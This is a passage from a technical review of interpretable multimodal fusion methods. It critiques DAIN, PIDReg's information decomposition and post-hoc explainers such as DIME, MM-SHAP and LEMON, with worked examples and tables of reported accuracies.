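Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DAIN*, let the components exchange information and activate only some of them for each input. They call the components interaction agents, but these are small networks rather than AI agents that use tools. The model has eight of them, three for synergy, three for uniqueness and two for redundancy. It works as follows:

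1. A controller merges the encoded modalities into one vector.
2. From this vector, it computes a weight for each agent and switches off those with the lowest weights.
3. It also computes how strongly each agent should influence every other.
4. The active agents process the merged vector and send compressed versions of their results to one another.
5. An attention layer combines the updated results into a prediction.

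The training loss consists of the task loss, a penalty for using many agents and connections, and a specialisation loss. The specialisation loss measures how much each agent's output changes when the model masks a modality. The published objective minimises this loss, which makes every agent less sensitive to missing modalities. I2MoE requires this only from its redundancy expert. The specialisation loss has the same formula for all eight agents, so swapping the names of two agents would not change their training, and nothing in the published loss makes a "synergy agent" learn synergy.

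This undermines the explanations that Chen and colleagues draw from the agents' activations. They report that synergy agents have a share of 0.41 for patients with mild cognitive impairment and 0.22 for people without impairment, and conclude that diagnosing impairment requires more complex interactions. But if the shares are totals for each group of agents, using all eight agents equally would give 0.375 for synergy, 0.375 for uniqueness and 0.25 for redundancy, which is close to the 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24 for mild impairment. Chen and colleagues also write that activation patterns are not formal explanations and recommend additional methods for high-stakes uses.

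DAIN had the best results among six models on all five datasets that Xin and colleagues used:

| Dataset and measure | Best baseline | DAIN |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI, accuracy (%) | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| MIMIC, accuracy (%) | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| IMDB, accuracy (%) | 49.8 | 51.7 |
| CMU-MOSI, mean squared error (lower is better) | 2.48 | 2.41 |
| ENRICO, accuracy (%) | 79.1 | 80.4 |

The baselines included MMoE but not I2MoE or MulT. The scores also can't be compared with those of Xin and colleagues because the set-ups differ too much. On ENRICO, for example, simple early fusion reached 78.0 per cent in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 42.4 per cent in Xin and colleagues'.

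Removing communication between the agents lowered accuracy on ADNI from 73.5 to 72.1 per cent, and keeping all agents active lowered it to 71.8. Communication and leaving some agents inactive therefore both seem to help with prediction, whatever the agents have learned.

The reported savings are less convincing. Chen and colleagues state that DAIN uses only 5.8 million of its 12.8 million parameters for an average input. But in their breakdown, the backbone, which runs on every input, has 8.2 million parameters, and the active agents, the controller and communication add about 2 million. The total of about 10.2 million is more than the 8.2 million they list for early fusion.

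## Regression with a built-in information decomposition

I2MoE's experts are named after types of information, but the model doesn't measure how much of each type there is. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (Ma and Yu, 2025) introduced PIDReg, a model that does. PIDReg performs regression, which means it predicts a number, such as a sentiment rating, instead of a category. During training, it estimates the unique, redundant and synergistic information in two modalities and uses these amounts as weights for combining them.

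### Three equations for four amounts

For two modalities Z₁ and Z₂ and a target Y, the decomposition has three equations, I(Z₁; Y) = R + U₁, I(Z₂; Y) = R + U₂ and I(Z₁, Z₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S. They contain four unknowns, so the equations alone do not determine their values. For example, raising R by 0.1 bits, lowering U₁ and U₂ by 0.1 bits each and raising S by 0.1 bits leaves all three equations true.

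Suppose a words score and a voice score are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the rating is their sum plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The rating then has a variance of 3. Knowing one score leaves a variance of 2, and knowing both leaves 1. For normal (Gaussian) distributions, the information is half the logarithm of the ratio between the variance before and after:

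I(Z₁; Y) = I(Z₂; Y) = ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.29 bits
I(Z₁, Z₂; Y) = ½ log₂(3/1) = 0.79 bits

All of these solutions fit the equations:

| Redundant | Unique to words | Unique to voice | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

To choose one, Ma and Yu use Liang and colleagues' definition, which is based on the least information the pair could carry about the target, given how each modality relates to the target on its own. This minimum, called the union information, equals R + U₁ + U₂. In the example, the words score and the voice score have the same relation to the rating, so the voice score could be an exact copy of the words score. The pair would then carry only 0.29 bits. Redundancy is therefore 0.29 + 0.29 − 0.29 = 0.29 bits, as in the last row.

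So the method classes as redundant everything that either score reveals, although the scores are independent. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, cite a result of Barrett's that explains why. When the target is a single number and the distributions are normal, redundancy equals the smaller of the two modalities' information about the target, and at least one modality has no unique information.

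High redundancy therefore doesn't show that two modalities contain the same evidence. Ma and Yu nevertheless conclude from high redundancy that, in CT scans, measurements of bone and air carry nearly identical information about a slice's position in the body.

The choice of definition matters more when the target consists of several numbers. Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order*, considers a target with two independent parts and two sources that each measure a different part. The sources have nothing in common, but four of the six definitions he compares give positive redundancy.

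### Why PIDReg assumes normal distributions

Finding the minimum requires a search over joint distributions, which is impractical when each modality is a long list of continuous numbers. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, researchers could originally compute the decomposition under this definition only for discrete or normal variables. Ma and Yu therefore train the encoders to produce representations that follow a multivariate normal distribution jointly with the target. Covariances then determine all the amounts of information, and the search only has to vary the covariance between the two modalities.

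*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) proved that searching only normal distributions doesn't change the minimum if each modality is jointly normal with the target. Sheelo and colleagues have since found a formula that replaces the search. For one analysis of brain scans, the formula cut the computing time from a projected 21 days to 14.5 minutes.

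### From amounts to a prediction

PIDReg works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each modality into 64 numbers and mixes them with random noise that has the same mean and covariance. A learned coefficient sets the proportion of noise.
2. The model ranks the targets and replaces them with the corresponding values of a normal distribution.
3. For each batch of training examples, it estimates the covariances and computes U₁, U₂, R and S.
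4. It divides the amounts by their total T to obtain weights. A coin flip, ξ = 0 or 1, decides which modality receives the redundant part: w₁ = (U₁ + ξR)/T, w₂ = (U₂ + (1 − ξ)R)/T and w₃ = S/T.
5. It combines the representations as Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + w₃(Z₁ ⊙ Z₂), where ⊙ multiplies them number by number.
6. A three-layer network turns Z into the prediction.

The training loss is

L = L_pred + λ₁L_CS + λ₂L_CMI + λ₃L_Gauss

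with each λ set to 0.1. L_pred is the mean squared error of the prediction. L_CS penalises each representation for departing from a normal distribution, and L_Gauss does the same for both representations and the target together. L_CMI is meant to keep each representation to information specific to its own modality. Once the amounts have barely changed for five passes through the data, PIDReg freezes the weights and continues training the networks.

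The published algorithm appears to keep the result of the last coin flip when it freezes the weights. On the CT data, redundancy makes up 57 per cent of the total, so the weight for bone would be either 0.59 or 0.02, depending on that flip. Users are therefore better off interpreting the four amounts instead of the weights.

### Errors and correlations

Ma and Yu compared PIDReg mainly with four opaque models (MIB, MoNIG, MEIB and DER), but not with MulT. The table shows the mean absolute error and the correlation with people's sentiment ratings. Each baseline figure is the best result among the four on that measure.

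| Dataset | Modalities | Error: best baseline | Error: PIDReg | Correlation: best baseline | Correlation: PIDReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | Words, voice | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.671 | 0.662 |
| CMU-MOSI | Words, face | 0.969 | 0.947 | 0.666 | 0.664 |
| CMU-MOSI | Voice, face | 1.428 | 1.400 | 0.224 | 0.149 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Words, voice | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.662 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Words, face | 0.651 | 0.642 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
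| CMU-MOSEI | Voice, face | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.262 | 0.228 |

PIDReg has the lowest error in five of the six rows, but the differences are small, and the paper averages three runs and does not report how much the runs varied. On CMU-MOSI, text alone already gives a correlation of 0.659.

The advantage is larger outside sentiment analysis. PIDReg locates CT slices on a scale from 0 to 180 with a root-mean-square error of 0.63, compared with 1.49 for MoNIG. For the temperature at which materials become superconducting, PIDReg's error is 10.4 degrees and MoNIG's is 14.6. When predicting people's ages from two kinds of brain scan, PIDReg is off by an average of 6.3 years across nine groups of test hospitals, compared with 6.8 years in the closest competitor's published results. PIDReg also predicts the position of a robot's arm from camera images and touch sensors, scoring 0.98 on a correlation-like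 measure, compared with 0.82 for MoNIG.

Ma and Yu also built a version for three modalities, which lowered the error to 0.899 on CMU-MOSI and 0.620 on CMU-MOSEI. A full decomposition with three sources has 18 amounts, which Ma and Yu merge into one redundant, one synergistic and three unique amounts. None of these five represents information that only two modalities share. Suppose the target consists of two independent bits, words and voice both reveal the first, and the face reveals the second. Their formula gives half a bit of redundancy and half a bit unique to each modality, although the face shares nothing with the others and neither words nor voice has any unique information.

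### Ablations

Removing the random noise from the encoders raised the error on CT scans from 0.63 to 0.84, but made almost no difference for superconductors. Varying the strength of the three penalties between 0.01 and 1 changed the error for superconductors by about 2 per cent. When Ma and Yu replaced the product of the representations with a more flexible learned combination, the error for words and face on CMU-MOSEI fell from 0.642 to 0.636, but accuracy at telling positive from negative sentiment fell from 80.6 to 67.3 per cent.

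They also trained the model on each modality alone. In the robotics task, where PIDReg had attributed almost all the information to vision, the mean squared error, in units of 0.0001, was 1.53 with both modalities, 1.84 with vision alone and 93.5 with touch alone. PIDReg had therefore ranked the two modalities correctly.

No ablation compares the computed weights with equal or freely learned ones, so the results don't show whether the information decomposition contributes to PIDReg's accuracy.

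### Amounts estimated from too few examples

On CMU-MOSI, Ma and Yu report a redundancy of 9.15 for words and voice, and 0.10 unique to voice, without stating the unit. If the unit is bits, voice alone would explain all but three millionths of the variance in sentiment. If it is nats, the other common unit, voice would explain even more. But PIDReg's actual predictions from words and voice correlate with the ratings at 0.662, which corresponds to about 0.42 bits.

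The likely cause is the batch size. On CMU-MOSI, PIDReg estimates covariances from 32 examples at a time, but each representation has 64 numbers. A weighted sum of 64 numbers can match 32 ratings perfectly by chance, which would count as infinite information. Sheelo and colleagues point out that the number of examples must exceed the combined dimensions of the target and the larger source, so at least 66 are needed here. With fewer, the result depends on the small constants the program adds to keep the calculation stable. This would explain why voice and face also have a redundancy of 9.15, although the model can barely predict sentiment from them. The brain-scan estimates come from even smaller batches of 20 examples.

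Batches of 256, as used on CMU-MOSEI, are large enough to run the calculation but too small for reliable results. Even if the representations were pure noise, 64 numbers would explain about a quarter of the variance within such a batch, and 128 about half. The first row of the table gives the amounts, in bits, that the method would report on average for pure noise. The other rows give the published amounts.

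| CMU-MOSEI | Unique to first | Unique to second | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise (calculated) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Voice, words | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Voice, face | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Face, words | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

If the published amounts are in bits, those for two of the three pairs are almost indistinguishable from noise. They are also nearly identical, although PIDReg's correlation with the ratings is 0.662 for one pair and 0.228 for the other. The amounts therefore can't support Ma and Yu's conclusion that both redundancy and synergy are high in sentiment data. Larger samples, shorter representations or the resampling corrections that Sheelo and colleagues recommend would reduce the problem.

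PIDReg's estimates also disagree with those from Liang and colleagues' method, which measures information separately from the fusion model. When Ma and Yu applied that method to words and voice on CMU-MOSEI, they obtained 0.70 for the information unique to words and no synergy. They call the two sets of results highly consistent because they see words as the dominant modality in both, but PIDReg's estimates of unique information are almost equal for words and voice. For voice and face, their comparison uses PIDReg's figures for CMU-MOSI instead of those for CMU-MOSEI.

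### Tests with known answers

Ma and Yu generated 10,000 artificial examples from three hidden variables. Both modalities contained the variable *r*, while *u₁* appeared only in the first and *u₂* only in the second. The target was

y = w_r tanh(r) + w₁ sin(u₁) + w₂ sin(u₂) + w_s u₁u₂ + noise

They varied the four weights and report that the estimated amounts rose and fell with them. When a unique term was missing, its estimated amount was close to zero. The pattern also held when they replaced the normally distributed variables with skewed or binary ones.

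These results are surprising for the synergistic term. Suppose the target is u₁u₂, the product of two independent variables that are symmetric around zero. A large u₁ then raises the target as often as it lowers it, so no function of u₁ alone covaries with the target, and the same is true of u₂. Each encoder reads only one modality, so training cannot create this covariance. With enough data, PIDReg's formula would give zero information, although the two modalities together determine the target completely.

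Chance correlations within batches could explain why PIDReg reports synergy anyway, since synergy is the largest amount in the noise calculation above. Another of Ma and Yu's experiments fits this explanation. They added increasing noise to the inputs of a mostly synergistic task until the share of variance that the model explained fell from 94 per cent to nothing. Meanwhile, the reported synergy rose from 52 per cent of the total at the lowest noise level to 66 per cent at the next, then stayed between 66 and 68 per cent.

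The failure follows from the normality assumption. If the representations and the target are jointly normal, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the representations, so it includes no interaction between modalities. Synergy can still be positive, as in the words-and-voice example, but it comes from adding together the evidence from each modality.

The penalty L_Gauss doesn't reliably detect violations of the assumption. It removes correlations between the 129 numbers (two representations and the target), pools the values from a batch, and tests whether the pooled values look normal. If the target is a product that the model has converted to a normal distribution, each number can look normal on its own and the pooled values can pass the test, even though the target depends on the modalities jointly.

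A test with images of handwritten digits avoids this problem. The task is to determine how far an image has been rotated. One modality is the pixels, and the other is features computed from them. The features can't add anything to the pixels, so their unique information and the synergy must both be zero. PIDReg's estimates were close, at 0.000 for the unique information and 0.076 for the synergy. The 0.000 is weak evidence, however, because for a single target number the formula always assigns zero unique information to the less informative modality.

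### Data, representations or predictions

Even a perfect estimate would describe the learned representations rather than the original data. An encoder can discard information about the target and change how much information the modalities share. Zhao and colleagues' method avoids these problems by using invertible networks, which preserve all the information while making the distributions closer to normal. Kolchinsky notes that PIDReg's encoders don't have to be invertible.

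The penalty L_CMI makes the difference larger. It is meant to measure the information a representation contains about the other modality beyond what its own modality contains. That quantity is always zero because each encoder reads only one modality, so an exact estimate would not affect training, but the approximate estimate does. A network could predict 85 per cent of the variance in the first modality's data from the second modality's representation without the penalty, and 33 per cent with it. The penalty thus removes shared information from the representations before PIDReg measures how much they share.

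Kolchinsky shows that the formula for union information is exact whatever the modalities' own distributions, as long as the target is normal and the error in predicting it from each modality is normal with a constant spread. Synergy is the total information minus the union information. Covariances can't detect non-additive relationships, so the total must be calculated with a method that can.

The amounts also don't explain PIDReg's predictions, because they measure information about the correct target, not about the model's output. In the words-and-voice example, synergy is 0.50 of 0.79 bits, so the product of the two scores receives 63 per cent of the weight. Yet the best prediction depends only on the sum of the scores, and the product has no correlation with the rating. The three-layer network after the fusion step can also discard, amplify or mix the weighted inputs. According to the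 published update rule, the encoders keep changing after the weights are frozen, so the weights may describe representations that the finished model no longer uses.

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* instead applies the decomposition to the decisions of language models that also process images. It finds high synergy in tasks that require reasoning or locating things in an image, and more reliance on language alone in tasks that require expert knowledge. The resulting profiles also predict how sensitive the models are to changes in a modality. The amounts of information that PIDReg reports have not been tested this way.

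PIDReg's explanations are also purely global, because every clip receives the same weights. But Yang and colleagues emphasise that the mix of redundant, unique and synergistic information varies from sample to sample. Ma and Yu leave explaining individual predictions to future work.

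## Explaining an opaque fusion model after training

Multimodal Routing, MRO, InTense and I2MoE need a special architecture or training loss. Many developers would rather keep an opaque model they already have, such as MulT, and work out after training what each modality contributed. Post-hoc methods usually run the trained model on altered inputs and compare the outputs. EMAP does this for a whole test set, and later methods also explain single predictions.

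### DIME: splitting one prediction in two

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, use EMAP's formula to split the model's output for one example into a unimodal part and an interaction part. They then explain each part with LIME, an older method that approximates a model near one input with a simple linear formula. For text and images, the procedure is:

1. Draw *N* examples, including the one to explain, and run the model on all *N*² pairings of their texts and images.
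2. Divide the image into regions and alter random selections of them, leaving the text unchanged.
3. For each altered image, recompute the unimodal part and the interaction part.
4. Fit a linear formula to each part, with one weight per region. A positive weight means that the region supports the answer.
5. Do the same for the words, leaving the image unchanged.

This produces four explanations, one for each modality in each part. Storing the outputs from step 1 reduces the new runs needed for each altered input from *N*² to *N*.

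In one example, LXMERT answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. The unimodal explanation of the image highlights a bottle, a wine glass and the table, any of which could suggest glass. The interaction explanation highlights only the table. Used on its own, LIME highlights parts of the table and the bottle, so a user couldn't tell whether the model had found the right object.

Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on pairs of ten-number vectors. The label depended on the sum of all the numbers plus the dot product of the two vectors, so the correct explanations were known. DIME's weights correlated at 0.98 with the true unimodal contributions and at about 0.95 with the true interactions. LIME alone correlated at 0.63 to 0.70 with both, roughly as expected if its weights reflected the sum of the two. The test suits DIME because, when one vector stays fixed, the dot product is a weighted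 sum of the other vector's numbers. A linear formula can fit that exactly, but it can rarely do the same for a large network.

Another test is weaker evidence than it seems. Lyu and colleagues changed the question about an image and found that the unimodal image explanation hardly changed, while the interaction explanation changed considerably. But the formula for the unimodal part averages over many texts, so its image explanation would stay almost the same for any model.

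They also asked five people with some knowledge of machine learning to judge whether text, image, interactions or a mixture determined LXMERT's answer to each of 52 questions. With LIME, their average confidence was 2.23 out of 5 and their agreement was 0.18, where 1 is perfect. With DIME, these rose to 3.77 and 0.57. Everyone saw the LIME explanation first, so part of the increase may come from looking at each example twice. The study also had no correct answers to check their judgments against, so they could have agreed confidently and still been wrong.

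DIME needs a model that outputs continuous scores, and Lyu and colleagues tested it only with two modalities. With three, it would take at least as much computation as EMAP and would need Wörtwein and colleagues' formulas to separate the bimodal interactions from the trimodal one.

### Shapley values

A modality's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output from adding that modality, taken over every possible order of adding the modalities. Suppose a sarcasm detector outputs 0 with neither text nor audio, 0.2 with text alone, 0.1 with audio alone and 0.9 with both.

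| Order | Added by text | Added by audio |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Audio first | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The two Shapley values add up to the full output of 0.9, and averaging removes the dependence on order that affects MultiModN. But an additive model that gave 0.5 for text and 0.4 for audio would have the same Shapley values. In the sarcasm detector, text contributes only 0.2 on its own and audio only 0.1. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, but it isn't visible in the Shapley values because half of it is added to each modality.

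*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) keeps the joint effect as a separate term. For the sarcasm detector, its method would give 0.2 for text, 0.1 for audio and 0.6 for their joint effect.

### MM-SHAP: shares for text and image

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, calculate a Shapley value φ for every word piece and image patch. They then add up the absolute values within each modality:

text share = Σ |φ| over text / Σ |φ| over text and image

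An exact calculation for 40 pieces would need about a trillion combinations, so the method samples 81 at random. It replaces missing words with a mask token and missing patches with black squares.

The score doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, which Parcalabescu and Frank consider its main advantage over accuracy-based measures such as the Perceptual Score. A model may use the image but misread it, and an accuracy-based measure would then miss the image's influence. But the score adds up absolute values, so if one word raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the text counts for 0.6 although its net effect is zero. Wenderoth and colleagues point out that the shares also have no term for interactions.

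Parcalabescu and Frank tested models that judge whether a caption matches an image, using captions with small errors. CLIP, which encodes text and images separately before comparing them, had an average text share of 50.7 per cent. LXMERT relied more on images, with a text share of 41.9 per cent, while four versions of ALBEF had text shares of 56 to 62 per cent.

The MM-SHAP paper uses its LXMERT result to dispute Gat and colleagues' finding that the model relies more on text. But the Perceptual Scores it quotes, 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images, come from question answering. On that task, MM-SHAP also gives text slightly more than half, at 51.5 per cent, so the choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. The inputs also affect the balance. On another set of images, replacing correct captions with random ones raised LXMERT's text share from 35.5 to 62.8 per cent.

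Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, adapted the method to language models that answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. Qwen-Audio was right 44 per cent of the time with an audio share of 0.23, while MU-LLaMA was right 30 per cent of the time with a share of 0.50. Qwen-Audio still used the sound despite its low share. When it correctly identified a bell, the audio segments that supported the word "bell" included the moment when the bell rang. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) uses similar shares for speech recognition from audio and video, and tracks how they change as the model generates its transcript.

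### MultiSHAP: pairs of words and image patches

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, calculate the interaction that MM-SHAP leaves out. For every pair of a word piece and an image patch, they estimate the Shapley interaction index, which Kim and colleagues also used to find synergistic pairs. For the sarcasm detector's text and audio, the published sampling formula again gives 0.6. (The formal definition in the paper divides the index by two, which would give 0.3.)

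A positive score means the two pieces have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which Wang and Wang call synergy. They call a negative score suppression, but it can also come from redundancy. If a word and a patch each raise the output by 0.8 and both together raise it by 0.9, the score is −0.7, although neither lowers the output.

For each example, they divide the sum of the positive scores by the sum of all absolute scores. They interpret a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the model relies mainly on synergy. The average ratios for four datasets were between 0.515 and 0.558. Random scores centred on zero would give about 0.5, so these figures are weak evidence of synergy. The ratio also doesn't show whether an answer is right. It was 0.41 when a model correctly answered that two dogs were not both white, and 0.62 when the model got the colour of a bottle top wrong.

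Explaining one example using 128 random selections of visible pieces took 70 seconds on a laptop. The method covers only pairs of pieces, so it cannot isolate an effect that needs three at once. Wang and Wang did not test the scores on a model whose interactions were known.

### LEMON: one formula for all modalities

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, fit a single linear formula, called a surrogate, to all modalities at once. They divide every modality into pieces, remove random selections of pieces, and record the model's output for each altered input. Each altered input *i* becomes a list *zᵢ* of ones and zeros that shows which pieces remain. The surrogate's weights β minimise

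(1/2N) Σᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ − β₀ − zᵢ · β)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σₘ τₘ‖βₘ‖ + λρ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here *yᵢ* is the model's output, and πᵢ gives more weight to inputs that resemble the original. The second term can remove a whole modality *m* from the explanation, and the third can remove single pieces. The factor τₘ corrects for the modality's size. A piece's importance is the absolute value of its weight, and a modality's importance is the norm of its block of weights, as in InTense.

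The surrogate has no interaction terms. If it were fitted to the sarcasm detector's four outputs with equal weights and no penalties, it would give text 0.5 and audio 0.4, the same as the Shapley values. But its estimate of every output would be off by 0.15, because no sum of a text effect and an audio effect can reproduce all four.

Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with DIME and MM-SHAP on VQA 2.0. The deletion score measures how far the model's output falls as they remove pieces of the input in order of supposed importance, so a higher score is better. Stability is the rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same prediction.

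| Model | Method | Deletion score | Stability | Model queries (thousands) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.28 | 0.92 | 180.9 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 96.0 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.10 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.41 | 0.55 | 263.6 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.99 | 0.69 | 103.6 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.37 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 20.6 |

LEMON came close to DIME's deletion scores with far fewer queries. The abstract's figure of 35 to 67 times fewer applies to CLIP. For LXMERT, LEMON used about 20 times fewer queries than MM-SHAP and 51 times fewer than DIME. Its speed gain over MM-SHAP was smaller, at 1.3 to 1.5 times.

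The absolute query counts are doubtful. In all six rows, the standard deviation is about 57 per cent of the mean, which is what a counter would produce if it was not reset between examples. The ratios between the methods could still be right if all the counters had this fault.

A second experiment used a model that detects abnormalities from a chest X-ray, clinical notes and vital signs. Across 24 findings, LEMON gave the X-ray an average of 68 per cent of the total weight, the notes 26 per cent and the vital signs 6 per cent. The eight most important image regions covered a median of 97 per cent of the area radiologists had marked. This makes the explanations plausible, but a model can reach the right diagnosis for other reasons. In one case of oedema (fluid in the lungs), almost all the weight given to the notes fell on the word "edema", so the model may have repeated what a clinician already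 suspected.

### MultiViz: can people predict the model?

*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output, including its errors. The tool combines several kinds of information. To find interactions, it measures how much each part of the image changes the output's sensitivity to a given word. In an additive model, this change is always zero.

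Fifteen people took part in the main experiment, three for each of five versions of the tool. Each version added one kind of information to the previous one. The table shows how often users correctly predicted the model's output on 20 examples per dataset.

| Information shown | VQA 2.0, LXMERT (%) | Film genres, low-rank fusion (%) | CMU-MOSEI, MulT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important parts of each modality | 55.0 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
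| Plus interactions | 65.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| Plus inputs that activate internal features | 61.7 | 56.7 | 78.3 |
| Plus other examples that activate them | 71.7 | 61.7 | 100.0 |
| Plus each feature's weight in the prediction | 81.7 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

The full tool clearly helped, and a larger test with 100 questions from VQA 2.0 gave a similar result of 80 per cent. Showing interactions helped less, adding two to six correct predictions out of 60. On CMU-MOSEI, the largest improvement came from showing other examples. Users may have predicted MulT's output by analogy with these examples without understanding how it combined words, voice and face. No group saw the inputs without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the simplest version helped.

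Two other studies measured confidence and agreement. In the first, 15 people named the concepts that LXMERT's internal features represent. Their confidence rose from 1.74 out of 5 with the simplest display to 4.50 with the full one, and their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.69. In the second, ten people sorted errors by whether the model had misread one modality, missed an interaction or combined the information wrongly. For LXMERT, their confidence was 2.15 without the tool and 4.21 with it, and their agreement was 0.14 without it and 0.60 with it. As in the DIME study, nobody knew the correct answers.

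Stronger evidence came from a software bug that MultiViz helped uncover, because the bug could be confirmed without relying on anyone's impressions. Three people using MultiViz found that two of the five internal features most active in LXMERT's errors concerned colour. The model was right only 5.5 per cent of the time when blue was either the correct answer or its prediction. Liang and colleagues then searched the code and found that a popular version of LXMERT's image encoder swapped the red and blue channels.

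### How to simulate an absent modality

To measure what a modality contributes, post-hoc methods need the model's output without it. Most networks can't run with an input missing, so researchers have to replace it with something else, such as zeros, an average or data from another example.

The choice of replacement inputs can matter more than the differences researchers want to measure. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* calculated the share of interactions in the same brain-tumour model with three replacements. It was 3.0 per cent with average inputs, 3.5 per cent with inputs from other patients and 12.1 per cent with zeros, which are unlike anything the model normally receives. By comparison, *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that its training method raised the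 share on UR-FUNNY from 5.8 to 7.3 per cent.

Masking errors are also larger for single predictions. When Wenderoth and colleagues applied InterSHAP to an exact exclusive-or function, the score for the whole dataset was 99.7 per cent, but the average score for single examples was 96.9 per cent. They attribute the difference to masking errors that cancel out over a dataset.

There is no agreed solution. *DocXEval* (2026) tries several replacements for each modality and picks the one that disturbs the model's performance least. This avoids bizarre inputs but favours replacements that make the modality look unimportant. "Which Modality Decides?" searches for alternative inputs to use as references, and acknowledges that the contributions depend on the search rules. For audio, Morais and Fuentes used silence. They mention noise and averages of neighbouring segments as alternatives, and consider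 the best choice an open problem.

A model that learns to handle missing data offers a more natural reference. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) uses such a model to calculate Shapley values for text, audio and video. When all three are absent, it uses an output the model has learned for this case instead of assuming zero. However, this method cannot be applied to an arbitrary existing model, because developers must plan for missing inputs before training.

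### Post-hoc or built-in explanations

Post-hoc explanation doesn't change a model's predictions, so its accuracy stays the same. Methods such as DIME and LEMON need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on systems already in use and can measure the same thing across very different architectures. If a model is too expensive to retrain, they may be the only option.

Their results are estimates, though, and can change with the values that replace missing inputs, the random sample and the type of surrogate. A linear surrogate can fit badly where the modalities interact. Users should at least check whether an explanation stays similar with different replacement values and in a second run, and how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs.

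MRO and InTense avoid these problems because they compute their terms as part of the prediction. The terms add up to the output exactly, without simulated inputs or extra runs. But leakage can still make the terms' labels misleading, so they need outside checks too. Post-hoc methods can provide these, as Wörtwein and colleagues' measure of leakage does.

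## Accuracy of the interpretable models against opaque ones

Unlike post-hoc explanation, building the explanation into a model could lower its accuracy, because the structure or the training loss restricts what the model can learn. In most published comparisons, the drop is between zero and about three percentage points, but these comparisons use encoders that newer models outperform.

### Gaps within each paper

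The table shows the gap between each interpretable model and an opaque model from the same paper. A negative number means the interpretable model did worse. Accuracy gaps are in percentage points. I2MoE uses MulT models as its experts.

| Interpretable model | Dataset and measure | Opaque baseline | Gap | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Routing | CMU-MOSEI, two-class accuracy | MulT | −0.8 | Not stated |
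| Multimodal Routing | CMU-MOSEI, seven-class accuracy | MulT | −0.2 | Not stated |
| Multimodal Routing | IEMOCAP, accuracy for four emotions | MulT | −3.4 to +0.5 | Not stated |
| MRO | CMU-MOSI, correlation | Single trimodal network | −0.001 | 5 folds |
| MRO | CMU-MOSEI, correlation | Single trimodal network | +0.004 | 5 folds |
| InTense | MUStARD, accuracy | MulT | −1.6 | 10 |
| InTense | CMU-MOSI, two-class accuracy | MulT | −3.0 | 10 |
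| InTense | UR-FUNNY, accuracy | MulT | −1.1 | 10 |
| InTense | CMU-MOSEI, two-class accuracy | MulT | −0.6 | 10 |
| I2MoE | CMU-MOSI, two-class accuracy | MulT | +3.1 | 3 |
| PIDReg | CMU-MOSI, words and voice, correlation | Best of four | −0.009 | 3 |
| PIDReg | CMU-MOSEI, words and voice, correlation | Best of four | +0.007 | 3 |

Whether an interpretable model looks more or less accurate than an opaque one can depend on the baseline. On CMU-MOSI, InTense scores 3.0 points below MulT but 4.5 points above a model that just joins the outputs of the same encoders, as Varshneya and colleagues report in their appendix. Some gaps are also no larger than the variation between runs. On CMU-MOSEI, InTense trails MulT by 0.6 points, while MulT's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7.

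### Why MulT's score differs by 13.9 points

Varshneya and colleagues report 82.7 per cent for MulT on CMU-MOSI, while Xin and colleagues report 68.8 per cent. This difference is about four times the largest gap in the table above. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Varshneya and colleagues | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Word features | GloVe, 300 numbers per word | Not stated for CMU-MOSI |
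| Data split | Follows the MultiBench benchmark | 70% training, 15% validation, 15% test |
| Neutral clips | Left out when measuring accuracy | Not stated |
| Runs | 10 | 3 |

Neutral clips can explain only a small part of the difference. If MulT guessed on neutral clips and was right half the time, they would have to make up more than 40 per cent of the test set to lower its accuracy from 82.7 to 68.8 per cent. Labels in CMU-MOSI are averages of five ratings, so labels of exactly zero should be much rarer than that.

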